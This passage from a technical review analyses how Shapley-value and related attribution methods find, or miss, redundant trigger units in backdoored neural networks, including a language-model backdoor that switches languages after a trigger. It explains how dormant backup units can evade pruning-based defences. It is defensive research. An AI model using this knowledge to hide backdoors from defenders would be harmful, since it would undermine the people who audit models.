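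Under v(S), a backup therefore counts as a copy, even if it does nothing until the other unit is removed. A pure counterweight does not count as a copy, because it contributes nothing of its own to the attack. Real units may lie between these extremes. If D could contribute only 2 points after C's removal, there would be self-repair but no working backdoor.

TAC is misleading for both networks. As long as C is active, the backup has the same output with and without the trigger, so its TAC is zero and a reference list of trigger units would omit it. The list would include the counterweight, because the trigger changes its contribution from 0 to −6, even though pruning it would strengthen the attack. Any defence that selects units by how much the trigger changes their activity could make the same two mistakes.

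Shapley values avoid both mistakes here, since the backup's value is positive and the counterweight's is negative. The backup gets credit because C is removed before it in half of all orders. Using the raw score as the payoff helped leave-one-out find ordinary copies, but the backup's leave-one-out score is still zero. A defender who prefers TAC could expose the backup by pruning C and then measuring the remaining units again. Doing the same in networks with known triggers would take fairly little computation and would show whether real backdoors have backups of this kind.

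## Scores that look for sets of neurons

A Shapley ranking gives each unit a single number, but a defender has to choose a set of units to prune. Several other methods better account for how units depend on one another. The m-of-k game is a simple way to compare them with Shapley values. In this game, a backdoor has k identical trigger units and works when at least m are active.

### Rescoring after each removal

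The most direct change is to delete the highest-ranked unit, recalculate all the scores and repeat. In ShapPruning, Guan and colleagues score the units only once, before pruning.

Each trigger unit in the m-of-k game starts with a Shapley value of 1/k. After one is deleted, the others have 1/(k − 1) each, as long as enough remain for the attack to work. With five trigger units and m = 1, each remaining unit's score rises from 0.2 to 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1 as the others are deleted. Recomputing the scores after each deletion adds little in such a simple game, because the original ranking already put all five units at the top.

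Rescoring is more useful in the removal test when the units have different roles. In the earlier two-layer network, either A or B carries the signal through the first layer and either C or D carries it through the second. All four units score 0.25, so a single ranking can't identify which pair to delete. Once the defender deletes A, the signal must pass through B. B's score rises to 2/3 and the scores of C and D fall to 1/6, so the defender deletes B next and the attack stops. The same procedure works if A and C share a layer instead.

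Rescoring also helps if the network collapses when it loses too many units, but only after the first correct deletion. In the collapse model of a network like Inception-v3, each of four copies starts with extra credit of only 0.43 times the background, so the defender still has to find the first copy while it is hidden in the background. Deleting that copy raises the extra credit of the other three to 5.7 times the background, and deleting another raises it to 85 times. Rescoring doesn't protect shared units, since a single shared unit never scores below any copy while the attack works. The selectivity test still needs a second score for accuracy.

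Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested a cheaper kind of rescoring on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone and has to supply the name Mary. Three attention heads normally write the name, and earlier researchers had identified eight backups. Removing the three main heads barely hurts the model, lowering its margin in favour of the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues scored every other head by how much its ablation effect grew once those three were gone:

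score = effect of ablating the head with the main heads removed − effect with them present

A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score measured on the intact model. But first removing three other heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The method depends on knowing which units to remove first, which a backdoor defender usually doesn't know.

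Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit on every score measured one unit at a time in the intact model. The proof doesn't cover Shapley values, which include coalitions where the main units are missing. In the m-of-k game, Shapley values also respond sooner than this score. With five copies and m = 1, ablating one more copy has no effect until the defender has removed the other four. GPT-2's backups were easier to detect because their contribution grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed.

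Repeating a search after removing what it found can also serve as a check for backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy in each of four models. The second search found almost nothing, but the paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many components. A second Shapley ranking could likewise miss a backdoor with many weak copies.

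### Interactions between pairs

The Shapley interaction index scores pairs of units instead of single ones. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived it from axioms much like Shapley's. For units i and j and a set S of other units, it starts from the difference between what the two add together and what they add separately:

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

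The index averages Δ over all sets S, with equal weight for each size of S. A positive value suggests that the units depend on each other, and a negative value suggests that they can replace each other. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) compares the first case to taking a minimum and the second to taking a maximum.

For two trigger units in the m-of-k game, only the number t of other trigger units in S matters, and t takes each value from 0 to k − 2 with probability 1/(k − 1).

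- If t = m − 2, the attack needs both units, and Δ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.
- If t = m − 1, either unit is enough, and Δ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.
- For any other t, Δ = 0.

When m = 1, t can't be m − 2, so only the negative term remains and the index is −1/(k − 1). When m = k, t can't be m − 1, so only the positive term remains and the index is +1/(k − 1). For every m in between, the two terms cancel and the index is 0, the same as for two idle units.

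The sign therefore helps with the removal test only at the extremes, where the defender can use it to decide whether to delete every copy or just one. It doesn't help with selectivity, and it ranks neurons less well than the Shapley value because it misses every encoding between those extremes. It also takes a lot of computation, since the 4,810 neurons of ResNet-18 form about 11.6 million pairs.

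Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number can't represent both kinds of interaction. They instead record the largest positive and the largest negative Δ separately. In the m-of-k game, both have magnitude 1 whenever m lies strictly between 1 and k, so trigger pairs no longer look idle. But the two numbers are the same for m = 2 as for m = 4, so the defender still can't use them to work out how many units to delete. Finding the largest values also requires searching many coalitions. Aghilar and colleagues' test on GPT-2 used ten players, which form only 1,024 coalitions.

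### Removing units and restoring them

All the leave-one-out scores so far start with a working attack and remove something. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why it can be better to start with a clean input and add something instead. For a backdoor, the first kind of experiment is to run the network on a triggered image and replace one unit's output with its output on a clean image, which tests whether the attack needs that unit. The second is to run the network on the clean image and insert the unit's output from the triggered image, which tests whether that unit is enough to produce the attack.

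*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* works out what the two experiments find for AND, OR and ADDER gates. The AND and OR gates are the extremes of the m-of-k game. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to the result.

| Gate | Removing one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output lost | no change |
| OR | no change | output restored |
| ADDER | output partly lost | output partly restored |

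Restoration can therefore recover the complete OR gates that removal misses, but not complete AND gates. The paper runs both experiments and classifies a connection as part of an OR gate if only restoration finds it. In GPT-2 small, the inputs to each OR gate nearly always had the same function, as expected of backups.

To check the classification, the paper removed one or two inputs at a time. Removing one input disabled an AND gate, so removing a second added little damage, while an OR gate was barely affected by losing one. These results cast doubt on a claim of redundancy in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which ablated features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Its redundancy ratio fell from 1.0 for single features to 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway, meaning that joint ablations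 had less effect than expected from the separate ablations. Spare copies in the m-of-k game show the opposite pattern, because the early removals do nothing and a later one does all the damage. Geneformer's pattern fits features that depend on one another at least as well as it fits redundant ones.

In the m-of-k game, removing one unit matters only if m = k and restoring one matters only if m = 1, so neither experiment detects encodings with 1 < m < k. The two experiments can also disagree in real models. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by each method in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the paired prompts differed by one word, but 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on a number task in GPT-2 XL.

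These results suggest changing how a Shapley-based defence represents an absent unit. It could give the unit its output on the same image without the trigger, instead of zero or an average. With every unit absent, the network would then classify the clean image, so v(∅) would be close to zero. Replacing only some units' outputs this way should also do less harm than zeroing them because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, outputs from a paired input tend to keep a network closer to its normal range. If the network no longer collapsed, each copy would again have a Shapley value of 1/k.

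When one copy is enough for the attack, the defender wouldn't need Shapley values. Restoring any copy into the clean run would raise the ASR from zero to 100%, however many other copies there were, and testing all of ResNet-18 would take 4,810 measurements. Shared units that respond identically with and without the trigger would become null players. The change improves all three tests in this simplified game, but this is an inference from the gate results, and none of the papers on Shapley-based backdoor defences has tested it.

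There are some obvious difficulties:

- **It needs pairs of triggered and clean images.** A defender with a reconstructed trigger can make them, but copies that respond only to a missing part of the real trigger stay hidden. TTBD's defender has real triggered images without their clean versions.
- **Units that pass on the signal also restore the attack.** In the two-layer network, all four units do so alone. If a later unit collects the signal from every copy and ordinary classification needs it too, pruning it would fail the selectivity test.
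- **Dormant backups stay hidden.** A backup contributes nothing in the original triggered run, so copying its output from that run restores nothing. Finding it still takes rescoring.

Restoration has worked on a real backdoor in a language model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. They ran each model on a fake trigger of the same length, inserted one attention head's average output from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. At most ten heads stood out on this measure.

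Three to six of these heads were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either group. Pruning these heads could therefore damage the model's ordinary French or German. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, the model's predictions got worse in German but did not change significantly in French in the two larger models. They attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, but redundant heads outside the ablated group could also explain it.

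A fast approximation may not safely replace these experiments. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used gradients to score features in language models with a French-switching backdoor. It warns that a feature in a late layer can score highly because it helps produce the French output, even if changing that feature doesn't control the backdoor.

### Contributions by the share of active units

A Shapley value averages a unit's contributions over coalitions of every size, and it is this averaging that hides m. A defender could keep the contributions separate instead. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) describes the Shapley value in terms of players who join independently, all with the same probability p. In the m-of-k game, a trigger unit makes a difference only if exactly m − 1 of the other k − 1 are active, so its average contribution at a given p is

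C(k − 1, m − 1) × p^(m−1) × (1 − p)^(k−m)

The table gives this contribution for a backdoor with five trigger units.

| | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0 |
| m = 2 | 0 | 0.422 | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0 |
| m = 3 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0 |
| m = 4 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.422 | 0 |
| m = 5 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.316 | 1 |

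Several earlier scores are single columns of this table. At p = 0 the contribution is the effect of restoring one unit to an otherwise inactive network, at p = 0.5 it is the Banzhaf value, and at p = 1 it is the leave-one-out score. The Shapley value is the average contribution over all p from 0 to 1, and it is 0.2 in every row.

The average of the whole row gives k, and the row's peak, at p = (m − 1)/(k − 1), gives m. The peak is at 0.25 for m = 2 and at 0.75 for m = 4, two cases the other scores couldn't tell apart. The defender can use k and m to work out how many units to delete. This improves the removal test, and it helps with selectivity because the defender can avoid deleting more units than necessary.

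Collecting the extra information takes almost no extra work, because the defender only has to record how many units were active each time the ASR changed. In a random ordering, the attack starts working when the m-th trigger unit is added, which happens on average when a share m/(k + 1) of all units is active. With k = 5 trigger units, this average is 33% for m = 2 and 67% for m = 4. Over 50 orderings, its typical error is under three percentage points, so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

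All this assumes that the network still works with most of its units removed. If it collapses after losing 10% of them, the ASR always changes while at least 90% are active, and the defender cannot obtain most of the results in the table. The defender would then need the clean-image outputs described above, or another form of ablation that prevents collapse.

### Learning a whole mask at once

A defender can also skip individual scores and optimise the whole set. The defender usually does this with a mask, which gives each unit a number between 0 (pruned) and 1 (kept), and adjusts all the numbers together.

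Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (2021) needs no trigger. It looks for a mask over the neurons that keeps the error on clean images low both when the network runs normally and when an adversary multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by the most harmful factors within a fixed range. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to activate the trigger units even on clean images. Using 500 clean images, the method reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points.

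This objective should suit redundant backdoors. If the mask removes one of two copies, the adversary can still activate the other, so the penalty remains until both are gone. The limit on the adversary's changes applies to each neuron separately, so it can also strengthen many weak trigger units together. But Wu and Wang didn't test networks with a known number of copies, and the method can miss a copy that is too strongly suppressed on clean images. Suppose a neuron receives a signal of 3 and has a bias of −8. In their experiments, the adversary can change each by up to 40%, which raises the sum only from −5 to 4.2 − 4.8 = −0.6, so the neuron still outputs zero.

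Researchers mostly use more recent masks to explain a model's behaviour. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn one ordering of a model's components that works for circuits of any size. At each training step, they pick a random number, keep roughly that many of the top-ranked components, replace the outputs of the rest with their outputs on a different input, and adjust the ordering to preserve the behaviour. Their method has the top score on a standard benchmark for locating circuits, 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

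A mask trained to preserve a behaviour has a different aim from a defence. With five copies and m = 1, a mask could preserve the attack perfectly with one copy and rank the other four anywhere, but a defender has to remove all five. (Arora and colleagues optimise a difference in raw scores, so extra copies could still earn a high rank if they add to it directly.)

According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, masks trained by restoration recover complete OR gates, whereas masks trained by removal keep only some of the inputs, and which ones they keep depends on the starting values. A defender could therefore train masks by restoration. Training several removal masks from different starting values and collecting every unit that any of them keeps should also find more of the copies.

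*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests for missing copies by ablating a component once in the extracted circuit alone and once in the full model. If the damage is much larger in the circuit alone, the full model probably contains a substitute that the circuit leaves out. The test exposed many missed components in a toy model built to contain redundancy. In the m = 1 game, the test works if the circuit contains exactly one copy. If the circuit contains two of five copies, ablating either one has no effect in the circuit or the full model, so the test doesn't detect the other three.

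### Rankings that remove redundancy

Some variants of the Shapley value deal with redundancy explicitly, but they do so to discard redundant features rather than find them. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) looks for the smallest set of features that predicts an outcome as well as the full set. A feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known, so MinShap replaces the average contribution with the minimum. In one example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, but the minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X₃.

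Giving spare features low scores is sensible for prediction, where they are unnecessary, but a spare copy in a backdoor keeps the attack working. MinShap gives every trigger unit in the m-of-k game a score of zero when k is at least 2. If m = 1, a unit adds nothing when another is already active, and if m is larger, it adds nothing when it is alone. MinShap therefore fails the ranking test completely. Zheng and Raskutti's guarantee assumes that a feature which adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set, which is false when m is greater than 1.

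Balestra, Maj and colleagues (2022), in *Redundancy-aware unsupervised ranking based on game theory*, keep one representative of each redundant group. They rank overlapping sets of genes, starting with the set that has the highest Shapley value. They then recalculate the remaining sets' values, subtract a penalty for overlap with the sets already chosen, and repeat. If a defender ranked five identical copies of a backdoor this way, one would come first and the maximum penalty would push the other four towards the bottom. Pruning from the top would then remove one copy and leave the attack working.

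Redundant players get similar Shapley values and end up close together in the ranking. Balestra and colleagues consider this a problem, but a defender needs redundant trigger units to rank together. After finding one trigger unit, a defender could even reverse Balestra and colleagues' penalty on redundancy and move similar units up the ranking. The similarity measure would have to reflect how units affect the output, not just how they respond to the trigger.
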